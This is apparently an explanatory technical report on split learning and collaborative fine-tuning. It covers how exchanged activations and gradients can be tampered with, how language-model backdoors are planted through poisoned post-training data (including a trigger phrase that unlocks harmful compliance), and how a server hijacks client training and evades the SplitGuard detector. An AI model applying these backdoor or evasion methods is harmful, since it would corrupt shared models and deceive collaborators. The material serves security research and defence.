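# Tampering with activations and gradients in split learning and collaborative fine-tuning of language models

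## How split training works and what the parties exchange

Split learning trains one neural network on computers that belong to different parties, who divide the network at some layer. One party, usually the owner of the data, runs the layers before the division, and another, usually with much more powerful hardware, runs the layers after it. During training, the data owner keeps the data itself but sends the outputs of its last layer, called activations, to the other party. The other party sends back gradients, which the data owner uses to adjust its layers.

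The parties send these numbers as tensors (arrays with one or more dimensions), and nothing in the basic method checks that a tensor is what the sender's layers computed. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, list the lack of this check among the method's limitations. A party that alters what it sends can make the finished model worse or teach it something the other parties never agreed to.

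Much of the research concerns backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour chosen by the attacker that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be in the input, like a small white square in the corner of a photograph or a rare string of letters in a sentence. In split learning, an attacker can also place it directly in the tensor that passes between the parties. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose. If the attacker wants photographs with the white square to be labelled "aeroplane", and the model gives that label to 930 of 1,000 such test photographs, the rate is 93%. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger also matters, because a model that failed on ordinary photographs would soon arouse suspicion.

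### Why anyone splits a model

Split training dates from 2018 and came out of medicine and finance, where data owners often may not share their records and rarely own large computers. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) described a protocol between "Alice", who has data, and "Bob", who has a supercomputer. Alice keeps her data to herself. Bob has his own interests too, since he controls the design of the network and keeps part of its weights. Later that year, *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) presented several versions for hospitals. A small clinic, for example, may have too few retina scans to train a diagnostic model alone and no legal way to pool them with other clinics' scans.

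An alternative is federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed weights to a server, which averages them. This also keeps the data on the client, but each client needs a machine that can train the whole model. Split learning moves most of that computation off the client. Vepakomma and colleagues report a comparison in which 100 clients trained VGG, an image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Each client used about 0.15 teraflops of computation with split learning and 29.4 with federated learning.

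Large language models need far more memory. The weights of BLOOM-176B, an openly released model with 176 billion of them, take up 352 GB in 16-bit precision. Fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of a finished model on new data, needs more still. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) estimates that fine-tuning all of BLOOM with Adam, a common optimiser, takes almost 3 TB. A hospital or law firm with one or two graphics cards cannot do this, but it can run the first few layers on its private text and let someone else run the rest.

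### One training step

The simplest arrangement is the two-part split, which has one client and one server. The client holds the model's first layers, f_c, with weights θ_c, and the server holds the remaining layers, f_s, with weights θ_s. In what follows, x is a batch of inputs and y is their labels, the correct answers.

1. The client runs its layers on the batch and obtains z = f_c(x; θ_c). The last of these layers is the cut layer. Its outputs z are the exchanged activations, which many papers call "smashed data".
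2. The client sends z and the labels y to the server.
3. The server runs its own layers, ŷ = f_s(z; θ_s), and compares the predictions ŷ with the labels. The result is the loss, L = ℓ(ŷ, y), a single number that grows with the error.
4. The server works backwards through its layers to find how the loss would change with each of its weights, ∂L/∂θ_s. At the bottom of its part it also obtains g = ∂L/∂z, the cut-layer gradient.
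5. The server updates its weights, θ_s ← θ_s − η ∂L/∂θ_s, where η is the learning rate (the size of the step), and sends g to the client.
6. The client carries the calculation on through its own layers and updates them: θ_c ← θ_c − η (∂z/∂θ_c)ᵀ g.

Gupta and Raskar show that this yields the same result as training on one machine. Applying f_c and then f_s is the same as applying the whole network, and the chain rule lets the backward pass be split at the same place without changing the gradients. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the split network reached 92.43% accuracy and the undivided one 92.45%. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, both reached 57.1%.

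The proof assumes, however, that the parties send the correct z, y and g. The client never sees the loss in this arrangement, so it learns about the model's errors only through g. The server knows the data only through z and y. Each side updates its weights using tensors it cannot recompute, so a change to one of them directly alters the recipient's update.

### Keeping the labels at home

In the two-part split the server receives the labels, and a label such as "diabetic" can be as sensitive as the scan that goes with it. Both papers of 2018 offer the same remedy, the U-shaped split. The client keeps the last layers as well as the first, and the server holds only the middle. If f_t stands for the client's last layers, the forward pass becomes

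z₁ = f_c(x), z₂ = f_s(z₁), ŷ = f_t(z₂).

The client sends z₁, receives z₂ back and computes the loss itself. In the backward pass, the client sends ∂L/∂z₂ to the server, and the server returns ∂L/∂z₁. Each step now sends four tensors across the network instead of two, which doubles the traffic, as *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Both parties also now send both activations and gradients, because the server supplies activations to the client's last layers and the client supplies the gradient used to update the server's layers.

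### Several owners of the same records

In the setups described so far, each client holds complete records, which is called horizontal partitioning. For example, several hospitals have different patients but record the same kinds of information about them. In vertical split learning, the parties hold different features of the same records. Shabbir and colleagues give the example of a bank and an online shop that build a credit-scoring model from what each knows about the same customers.

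Before training, the parties must find out which records they have in common. *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (2024) describes this as a separate phase in which they match record identifiers. Each party k then runs its own first layers on its own features, z_k = f_k(x_k). The party with the labels collects these outputs, which this branch of the literature calls "embeddings", and concatenates them. *Towards Active Participant Centric Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) calls this party the active party and describes how it computes predictions from the concatenated vector, updates its own layers, and sends each participant the gradient for that participant's part of the vector, g_k = ∂L/∂z_k.

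Participants without labels see only their own features, activations and slice of the gradient. Even so, *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks in which such a participant infers the labels from the gradients it receives.

### Taking turns and training in parallel

In Gupta and Raskar's protocol for many clients, the server trains with one client at a time. The next client fetches the latest client-side weights, either directly from the client that trained last or from a server that stores them in encrypted form, and continues training from them. If the data arrives in the same order, the result again matches training on a single machine. Each client thus inherits a first part of the model that others have trained, and it cannot know how they trained it.

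Taking turns is slow, because every client but one sits idle. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, combined the split with the averaging of federated learning, and the result goes by the name of split federated learning. It uses two servers. The main server runs the later layers. The fed server, a much lighter machine, only averages the clients' first parts. All clients run their layers at the same time and send their activations and labels to the main server, which returns a cut-layer gradient to each. The clients then send their updated first parts to the fed server, which forms the weighted average

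θ_c ← Σ_k (n_k / n) θ_c,k

and sends it back to everyone. Here n_k is the number of examples that client k holds and n is the total.

There are two versions, and they differ only on the main server. In version 1, the server processes each client's activations separately, in parallel, and averages the resulting gradients of its own weights in proportion to n_k / n. In version 2, it processes the clients one at a time in random order and updates its weights after each. Averaging therefore dilutes each client's effect on the server's layers in version 1, while in version 2 each client's activations change those layers at full strength before the server processes the next client's. Thapa and colleagues introduced version 2 hoping to improve accuracy. Either version can use the U-shape if the clients want to keep their labels.

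### Pipelines

Engineers also split networks that are too large for one processor, even when no data needs to stay private. In pipeline parallelism, consecutive groups of layers, called stages, run on different machines. Stage i receives activations h_{i−1} from the previous stage, computes h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}; θ_i), and sends h_i to the next stage. In the backward pass, it receives ∂L/∂h_i from the next stage and sends ∂L/∂h_{i−1} to the previous one.

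*GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) made it efficient to train a model split into stages on different machines. It divides each batch into micro-batches, so that one stage can work on the second micro-batch while the next stage works on the first. The machines add up the gradients from all the micro-batches and update their weights once at the end of the batch, and the result does not depend on the number of stages. They only need to exchange the activations at the boundaries between stages and the corresponding gradients, so they do not need very fast connections.

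GPipe's machines are all in one organisation's data centre and can be trusted. But the traffic between them has the same form as in split learning, and a chain of stages run by different owners is split learning with more than one cut. Gupta and Raskar sketched such a chain in 2018 as a way to hide who was sending the data. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) moved pipelines out of the data centre and onto cheap, unreliable machines that form temporary chains at random and regroup when one fails. People have since trained language models on machines that strangers contribute.

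In such a system, several workers usually run copies of the same stage, each on a different batch. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with data parallelism, where every worker holds the whole model and sends only weight gradients. A coordinator can compare those gradients before combining them, whereas in a pipeline the next stage computes directly on whatever it receives. *SENTINEL* assumes that honest workers run the first and last stages, which handle the users' data and the loss, but that anyone may run the stages in between.

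### What is different about language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For a text x⁽¹⁾, x⁽²⁾, x⁽³⁾ and so on, the correct answer at position t is simply the token that follows, y⁽ᵗ⁾ = x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾. Take the sentence "The patient has diabetes". The inputs are "The patient has" and the labels are "patient has diabetes". A client that uses the two-part split for this kind of training sends the server its whole text apart from the first token, and keeping the inputs at home achieves almost nothing. (If the task is to sort film reviews into good and bad, the labels are ordinary categories and the problem does not arise.)

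This makes the U-shaped split the natural choice for private text, but text can still leak. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a U-shaped system in which the server also averages the clients' updates, and so holds a current copy of their last layers. The server can run those layers on its own output z₂ and read off the predicted next tokens. Adding noise to the activations helps little, because the server decodes with the same predictor the parties are training, and noise strong enough to prevent this would also ruin the training.

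The activations also reveal the text more directly. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, split GPT-2, a small twelve-layer model, after the sixth layer. Their attacker only observed the traffic and had the publicly released weights of the first six layers. It recovered 94.20% of the tokens from the activations alone, and 97.38% when it also used the cut-layer gradients, which carry a signal about the following token. Adding the gradients raised the share of 32-token passages it rebuilt without error from 13.71% to 37.77%.

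Gupta and Raskar argued that the server could not reconstruct Alice's data because it would need her weights, and a layer with N outputs can arrange them in N! equivalent ways. That argument is somewhat persuasive when Alice starts from random weights, but barely so when she starts from a public model and fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. An attacker who wants to tamper can also use the public weights as a ready copy of much of the network that the split was supposed to hide.

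Fine-tuning also leaves most of a language model unchanged. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + AB.

If W₀ is d by k, A is d by r and B is r by k, with r much smaller than d or k. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and r = 8, the two small matrices, called adapters, together contain 65,536 values, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. *SplitFT* (Shan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the trainable share at roughly 1%. Its system places adapters on both sides of the cut and averages the clients' adapters.

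Other designs train nothing on the server. Jin and colleagues' system and Petals both keep the middle part of the model frozen. In Petals, volunteers run the layers of a large public model, pass activations along a chain and return gradients, while only the client owns and updates the parameters it trains. A client cannot change the frozen part, but a dishonest server can still return false activations or gradients, which affect the client's trainable weights.

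LoRA reduces the number of weights that change during training but not the size of the exchanged tensors, which depends on the model's width, the number of texts in the batch and their length. For a batch of 4 texts of 1,024 tokens each, in a model of width 4,096, the exchanged activations contain 4 × 1,024 × 4,096 values, about 16.8 million, or 34 MB in 16-bit precision. The cut-layer gradient has the same shape, so one step moves about 67 MB in the two-part split and about 134 MB in the U-shaped split. Each token is represented by 4,096 numbers, and a person can't tell by reading them whether they are correct.

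In many projects called collaborative or federated fine-tuning, the participants do not exchange activations. Each participant holds the complete language model, trains adapters on its own text and uploads only the adapters or the changes to them. These schemes have their own security problems, but they are outside the scope of this report. Split federated systems are a mixed case because their clients exchange activations with one server and weights with another.

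### Who sees and who can alter what

The table lists what each party receives directly in each arrangement. It omits what a party might infer, which Politis and Pappas found can be nearly everything when the data is text. The last column lists changes a party can make to what it holds or sends while otherwise following the protocol.

| Arrangement | Who sees the inputs | Who sees the labels | Who sees the exchanged activations | Who sees the cut-layer gradients | What each party could alter |
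|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part split | Client | Client and server | Client and server | Client and server | Client: inputs, labels, activations. Server: the labels it uses in the loss, the gradient it returns |
| U-shaped split | Client | Client | Client and server, at both cuts | Client and server, at both cuts | Client: inputs, labels, the activations and the gradient it sends. Server: the activations and the gradient it returns |
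| Vertical split learning | Each party, its own features only | The active party | The active party sees all; each other party sees its own | The active party sees all; each other party sees its own slice | Party without labels: its features and activations. Active party: labels, its own features, every gradient it returns |
| Sequential split learning | Each client, its own | As in the two-part or U-shaped split | The client whose turn it is, and the server | The client whose turn it is, and the server | As in the two-part or U-shaped split; each client could also alter the weights it hands on |
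| Split federated learning, versions 1 and 2 | Each client, its own | Each client and the main server; clients only, with the U-shape | Each client and the main server | Each client and the main server | Client: inputs, labels, activations, the weights it uploads. Main server: the gradients it returns. Fed server: the averaged client weights. With the U-shape, clients also send gradients and the main server also returns activations |
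| Pipeline parallelism | First stage | Last stage, which computes the loss | The two stages on either side of each cut | The two stages on either side of each cut | First stage: inputs and the activations it sends. Middle stage: activations sent forward, gradients sent back. Last stage: labels and the gradient it sends back |

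## How altering exchanged tensors differs from poisoning data

Data poisoning means that a dishonest party changes training examples or their labels before the honest computation runs on them. Tensor tampering means that it changes or replaces activations, cut-layer gradients or transmitted labels after the honest computation has produced them. For example, a hospital that draws a small white square on its scans and then follows the protocol exactly has poisoned its data. If it instead left the scans alone but multiplied its activations by −1 before sending them, it would be tampering with a tensor.

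### What each attacker can send

In the two-part split, a client that poisons its data can swap the input x for any other input x′. But it still runs its layers honestly, so the server always receives a member of the set

R = { f_c(x′; θ_c) : x′ is a possible input }.

A client that tampers can send any tensor of the right shape. If the tensor has d values, the client can choose any point in ℝᵈ, and R is only part of that space. For example, many networks apply max(0, a) at the end of a layer. No input can make such a layer output a negative number, but an attacker can send one.

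For text, R is a tiny fraction of all possible tensors. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,812 possible texts of 1,024 tokens. In a model of width 4,096, the activations for one such text contain about 4.2 million values, which at 16 bits each can be set in roughly 10^20,000,000 ways. Nearly all the tensors a tampering client could send therefore correspond to no text.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a related result about activation steering, in which someone adds a vector to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour. With probability 1 over the model's random initial weights, no prompt produces exactly the steered activation. This holds both for random vectors and for the usual kind, computed as the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. One can choose a vector that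 makes a steered activation equal to a natural one, but the two sequences then diverge at the next token. The proof rules out only exact matches. Someone who poisons data needs an activation close enough to have the same effect, and the theorems don't establish how close a prompt can come.

People who poison data usually prepare it once, before training starts, whereas a party that tampers with exchanged tensors can choose a new one at every step, after seeing what came back from the last. Tampering leaves no corrupted dataset behind, and it may require neither the inputs nor the labels. A middle stage in a pipeline receives neither, yet it can reverse the sign of everything it passes on. Lu, Yuan and colleagues tried this attack on several models in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023). An attacker who wants a specific result, such as a particular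 wrong label, usually needs to know more.

### A worked example

The smallest possible split network has one weight, w, on the client and one weight, v, on the server. The prediction is y, the label is t, and the loss is ½(y − t)². One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 goes as follows.

1. The client computes h = wx and sends it.
2. The server computes y = vh and the error e = y − t.
3. The server computes the gradient for its own weight, eh, and the cut-layer gradient, g = ev.
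4. The server sets v ← v − 0.1eh and sends g to the client.
5. The client sets w ← w − 0.1gx.

At the start, x = 1, w = 2, v = 0.5 and t = 1. The table shows one honest training step and four ways of interfering with it.

| What someone changes | h at the server | y | t | e | eh | g at the client | x at the client | New v | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
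| Activation, from 2 to −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Input, from 1 to −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Label, from 1 to −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Returned gradient, from 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

In honest training the prediction is already right, so every gradient is zero and neither weight moves.

Now suppose someone changes h from 2 to −2 in transit. The server predicts −1, which is 2 below the label, and lowers v to 0.1. It also returns a gradient of −1, so the client raises w to 2.1 to increase h, even though the real h needed no correction.

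If the client trains on x = −1 instead, the server receives the same −2, so it makes the same update and can't tell the two cases apart. Only the client's update differs. The client multiplies the returned −1 by its actual input, which is also −1, and w falls to 1.9.

Changing the label leaves the activation unchanged and reverses the error. Both weights end up at the same values as with the poisoned input, because reversing the input and reversing the label have the same effect on the squared error in a network this simple. Storing a wrong label on the client is data poisoning. Changing the label in transit or using a different one in the server's loss is not, but it produces the same weights.

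The false gradient changes only the client's weights, since the server has already computed its own update. (In a U-shaped split, a false gradient from the client would change the server's weights too.) After this step the model predicts 0.95 for x = 1, where the right answer is 1, compared with 0.21 after the flipped activation and 0.19 after the poisoned input or label. The false gradient has a mild effect here only because it is small. A gradient of 100 would take w to −8 and the prediction to −4.

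An attacker who controls both tensors can also imitate the poisoned input perfectly by flipping h on the way out and g on the way back. Similarly, *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that in federated learning, an attacker who can send any model update can always send the one that poisoned data would have produced.

### How closely poisoned data can imitate a false tensor

In the example, a client that poisons its data can set h to any number by choosing x = h/w. With real layers, it can't always produce the exact activation z* it wants to send. But because it owns f_c, it can use ordinary gradient descent to search for an input x′ that minimizes ‖f_c(x′; θ_c) − z*‖².

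Most of the evidence on how well poisoned data can imitate tampering comes from federated learning, where the data imitates a false gradient of the weights. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani et al., 2022) proves that the two attacks are equally powerful under certain conditions. If an attacker can drive the shared model to a chosen target by sending false gradients that converge, then some dataset brings the model as close to that target as the attacker wants, and vice versa. The proof requires a convex loss, which has no suboptimal local minima for training to get stuck in. Linear and logistic regression meet this requirement, but neural networks don't.

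*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compared two attackers on neural networks. One sent false gradients, and the other sent images optimised so that their gradients resembled the false ones. To make the comparison fair, both attackers could see the current weights and prepare a new contribution at every step. On CIFAR-10, false gradients making up 1% of the contributions reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. This happened with each of three attacks, under both plain gradient descent and Adam.

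The poisoned images were less effective. At 1%, the best of the three attacks made three of four training runs collapse under plain gradient descent, while the other two only slowed training slightly. Under Adam, the best attack lowered peak accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3% at 1%, and only to 62.1% at 20%. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the gap to the limited range of possible images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical network, and the attack became weaker the closer the images had to stay to real ones.

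In neural networks, then, poisoned data can sometimes have the same effect as false gradients, but less reliably. These figures don't carry over directly to split learning. A split-learning client's task is easier in one way, because it only has to match the tensor at the cut, but harder with text, because it must choose whole tokens and can't adjust them gradually. The client can also change its data at every step, because nobody else sees its dataset, so timing distinguishes the two attacks less clearly in split learning than it does elsewhere.

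### Data, weights and tensors

A client can also alter the weights of its own part of the model. This differs from both data poisoning and tensor tampering, but the literature often conflates the three. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a review of attacks on split learning, lists false activations with poisoned samples under targeted poisoning, and again with false gradients and altered weights under "model poisoning". Shabbir and colleagues separate the attacks better, putting flipped labels in one class and "embedding poisoning", their term for altering activations before sending them, in another.

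A false activation affects one training step, although the update it causes stays in the recipient's weights. Altered weights affect every input that later passes through them, including other clients' inputs once those clients receive the weights, directly or through averaging. A party with altered weights can then compute honestly, and everything it sends will be the correct output of its layers. One attack on language model pipelines works this way, through the weights of a single stage.

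The attacker's powers differ across papers on split federated learning. In *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (2023), a malicious client can change only its own training data. In *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022), 20% of the clients are malicious, and each can change the weights and gradients of its part of the model. The malicious client in *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) hides its attack by scaling down the gradients it sends, so that the server's weights barely change while it uses the shared model to reconstruct other clients' data.

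*TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) defines four kinds of poisoning and tests them side by side. Data poisoning replaces an input x with x + δ_x and keeps its label. Label poisoning changes the label to another class. Weight poisoning replaces the weights θ with θ + Δ_θ before they are averaged, and "smashed poisoning" replaces the activations z with z + δ_z. In one experiment, 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, learned to recognise handwritten digits, with plain averaging and no defence. Accuracy without an attack was 95.6%. It fell to 10.7% with poisoned data, 18.6% with altered weights and 60.0% with false labels, but only to 91.9% with altered activations. Altered activations did more harm when the clients held different mixes of digits, reducing accuracy from 93.6% to 75.0%.

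So the party with the most freedom doesn't necessarily do the most damage. The damage depends on how the attacker uses that freedom, and adding a perturbation to the activations uses little of it. The four perturbations have no common scale, so the ranking may well change with their sizes.

### Where the trigger lives

The difference between data and tensors matters most for backdoors, because it determines who can use them after training. Let y* be the label that the attacker wants. An input trigger τ is a change to the input such that

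f_s(f_c(x + τ)) = y*,

where "+" stands for any way of inserting the trigger, including adding a phrase to a prompt. An activation trigger δ is a change at the cut such that

f_s(f_c(x) + δ) = y*.

A backdoor with an input trigger still works after the attacker leaves at the end of training. It remains in the finished model when the two parts are combined, and anyone who knows the trigger can use it. An activation trigger works only if somebody adds δ at the cut while the model is in use, so the attacker must still be taking part at inference. If a hospital trains a model with others and later runs all of it on its own computer, the attacker can no longer add δ.

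Activation triggers therefore suit vertical split learning, where each party has to keep supplying its features for every prediction. By contrast, a dishonest server that wants a backdoor triggered by the input has to teach the client's layers to respond to the trigger without access to the client's data.

A client may be able to turn a trigger δ added to activations into one placed in the input. It could search for an input x′ whose activation f_c(x′) is close to f_c(x) + δ. If it can alter its own weights, it could also train its layers to add δ whenever the input contains a certain pattern. The backdoor would then still work after the collaboration ends, provided those layers are part of the finished model.

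### Poisoning the data of a language model

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) shows what data poisoning can do to a language model when no one tampers with the computation. It covers post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests with good answers. Then they use pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs directly. The older method trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to raise the language model's scores. The data for each stage often comes from a different outside source, so Sanderson and colleagues asked what happens when attackers poison more than one stage.

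Sanderson and colleagues tested an attack meant to make a model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt ended with the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." The fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The attackers added the phrase to some of these requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, they added the phrase and swapped the better and worse answers. The models tested were Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

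Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) gave an attack success rate of over 90% after supervised fine-tuning. Clean preference training with either DPO or PPO then reduced it to nearly zero. The table gives the success rates after DPO for Qwen3 1.7B.

| Share of refusals poisoned in supervised fine-tuning | Share of preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
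| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker limited to 1.5% poison does better to split it between the stages than to use it all in one. But the percentages refer to different datasets, so equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of examples, and 0.5% of the refusals is only 22 or 23 examples. The more solid finding is that clean preference training only made the backdoor dormant, and a little poison in the next stage brought it back.

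With PPO, neither attack had much effect alone, even when the attackers poisoned 5% of the reward model's pairs. The attack worked on the larger models when they also poisoned 2% of the refusals, though Qwen3 1.7B resisted it. A clean DPO stage between the two attacks largely suppressed the first backdoor, and poisoning the reward model afterwards did not restore it.

None of these attackers tampered with the computation. Sanderson and colleagues assume a trusted compute provider and explicitly exclude systems in which untrusted machines generate some of the training answers. Their attackers choose the poisoned data in advance and have no influence after handing it over. A party that tampers with tensors could keep reinforcing a backdoor as long as it takes part in training. However, once the poisoned model is finished, it needs no further help from the attacker, because any user can activate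 the backdoor by typing the phrase.

### What a defender can examine

Data poisoning leaves a dataset that defenders can inspect. In the post-training example, a defender who suspected the phrase could find every poisoned example with a text search. But the dataset often doesn't prove that anyone poisoned it. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that an attacker can hand over all its data and prove that it did every computation correctly. It can also insist that the data is genuine, which is hard to refute in areas such as content moderation, where people disagree about the right answer. Discarding unusual data there may mean discarding the views of a minority.

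Tensor tampering leaves no bad dataset, but z no longer equals f_c(x; θ_c), so anyone who has x and θ_c can run the layers again and compare the results. Lu and colleagues do this in a pipeline by giving each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers. They argue that without this copy, a stage couldn't establish that even an all-zero tensor was false. In split learning, the server can't run this check because it doesn't have x. Storing the tensors for a later investigation is also difficult, since at the 67 MB per step calculated earlier for a two-part split, 10,000 steps would take up 670 GB.

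Recomputation doesn't expose altered weights if the defender recomputes with those same weights. If clients upload their weights, a server can compare them, but this can reduce accuracy when the activations have been altered. In Xie and colleagues' experiment with digits, taking the median of the clients' weights instead of the mean raised accuracy from 10.7% to 88.9% under data poisoning but lowered it from 91.9% to 75.1% under altered activations.

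Xie and colleagues therefore favour checking the activations as they reach the server. Poisoned inputs and altered weights also tend to affect these activations, so one check could catch several kinds of attack. But it can also flag honest clients, such as a clinic whose activations are unusual because it treats mostly rare diseases.

A sharper test is possible in principle for language models. Mishra and colleagues used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, and found no prompt that matched steered activations. A server that knew the current weights of the client's layers could run the same search and reject any activations that no text produces, but the search would also reveal the client's text to the server.

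## Hijacked gradients, flipped labels and degraded models (2021–2024)

A client can't easily check the gradients it receives either, so it applies whatever arrives. *Unleashing the Tiger*, by Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, released in late 2020 and presented at a security conference in 2021, showed how a server can exploit this. In the paper's feature-space hijacking attack, the server drops the task the clients agreed on and returns gradients of a loss it chose itself.

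### Training the client for another purpose

The aim of the attack is to reconstruct the clients' data. The server needs some unlabelled examples of the same general kind, such as photographs of faces if the clients hold photographs of faces. It doesn't need to know the structure of the client's layers, their weights or even the task. It trains three networks of its own:

- an encoder, Enc, which turns a public example x̃ into a tensor with the same shape as the exchanged activations;
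- a decoder, Dec, which turns such a tensor back into an image;
- a discriminator, D, which estimates the probability that a tensor came from Enc and not from the client.

With z = f_c(x) for the client's activations, as before, the three losses are

L_auto = ‖Dec(Enc(x̃)) − x̃‖²

L_D = log(1 − D(Enc(x̃))) + log D(z)

L_client = log(1 − D(z)).

The server minimises the first two losses by updating its own networks. To minimise L_client, it sends the client ∂L_client/∂z in place of the true cut-layer gradient, and the client applies it in its ordinary update. Over many steps, the client's layers come to produce activations that D can't distinguish from the encoder's. The decoder can then invert these activations too, so Dec(f_c(x)) is close to x. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make convincing images in much the same way, except that here the client unknowingly does part of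 the training.

Pasquini and colleagues obtained accurate reconstructions of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) within 1,000 training steps. Handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) took about 2,000 steps and celebrities' faces (CelebA) about 3,000. Giving the client more layers slowed the attack but barely changed the final quality. The public examples did not have to match the private ones closely. With CelebA as its public set, the server reconstructed photographs of infants from another collection, although CelebA contains no infants. In another test, the public set lacked all images of one digit. The server still reconstructed that digit, and the error was only slightly larger unless the missing digit was zero.

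The U-shaped split doesn't prevent the attack. The server sends made-up activations to the client's last layers, ignores the gradient that comes back, and hijacks the first layers as before. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a party anywhere in a longer chain could do the same, by discarding the gradient it receives and passing back one of its own.

The method can also be used for attacks other than reconstruction. With a classifier in place of the decoder, the attacker could infer the sex of the person in each photograph from the activations with over 90% accuracy. Later researchers used the same idea to plant backdoors.

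A client may not notice that the model is useless for its real task, because it relies on the server to report the model's accuracy, and a dishonest server can invent the figures. In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) tested whether the client could instead detect the problem by fitting a simple classifier to its own activations. On MNIST, this classifier reached 92.13% accuracy after honest training and 91.54% when the server had trained on random labels, so the client would have had almost no way to tell the two apart. They also cite tests by Gawron and Stubbings in which adding noise to the returned gradients only delayed the attack.

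### Testing the server with wrong labels

SplitGuard, the detector that Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek propose, exploits the fact that L_client contains no labels. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. An honest server computes its loss from them, so it returns gradients that push the model away from what it has learned. A hijacking server ignores the labels, so its gradients look much the same as usual. Because the client is itself tampering with the labels it sends, it skips its own update after each such batch to limit the harm.

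The client collects the gradients from random-label batches in a group F and those from ordinary batches in a group R, which it splits at random into R₁ and R₂. Let θ(A, B) be the angle between the sums of the gradients in two groups, and d(A, B) the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

S = [θ(F, R) d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + ε],

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The second product in the numerator measures how much ordinary batches differ from one another. S is therefore high when wrong labels change the gradients by more than chance would. A logistic function converts S to a score between 0 and 1, and the client suspects an attack when the score is below 0.9.

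Erdoğan and colleagues tested SplitGuard with ResNet, a type of image network, during the first epoch (pass through the data). For each dataset, they ran honest training and the hijacking attack 100 times. They compared several decision rules, and every rule detected every attack. The table shows the fastest rule, which flags an attack after a single low score, and the slowest, which averages the scores in groups of five and takes a majority vote.

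| Dataset | False alarms, fast rule | Share of epoch before detection, fast rule | False alarms, voting rule | Share of epoch before detection, voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

False alarms are most common on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The network reached only 36.5% accuracy on it after three epochs, and wrong labels have little effect on a model that has barely learned its task. Voting reduces the false alarms but gives the server more than half an epoch to attack. This delay matters less for difficult images, because the attack also takes longer on them. When the voting rule stopped the server, its reconstructions of CIFAR images still lacked their distinguishing features.

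A malicious server can try to avoid detection by averaging its attack loss with the honest training loss, which makes its gradients depend partly on the labels. SplitGuard still detected this attack in all 100 runs on every dataset.

### A server that recognises the test

In 2023, Fu, Ma and colleagues defeated SplitGuard in *Focusing on Pinocchio’s Nose* with an attack called SplitSpy. The server trains an honest model alongside the hijacking one and uses the honest model to look for wrong labels. The server scores each example x as 1 − P_y(x), where P_y(x) is the probability that the honest model gives to y, the label the client sent. Randomly labelled examples usually score high. The server returns honest gradients for the highest-scoring 10% to 40% of examples and hijacking gradients for the others.

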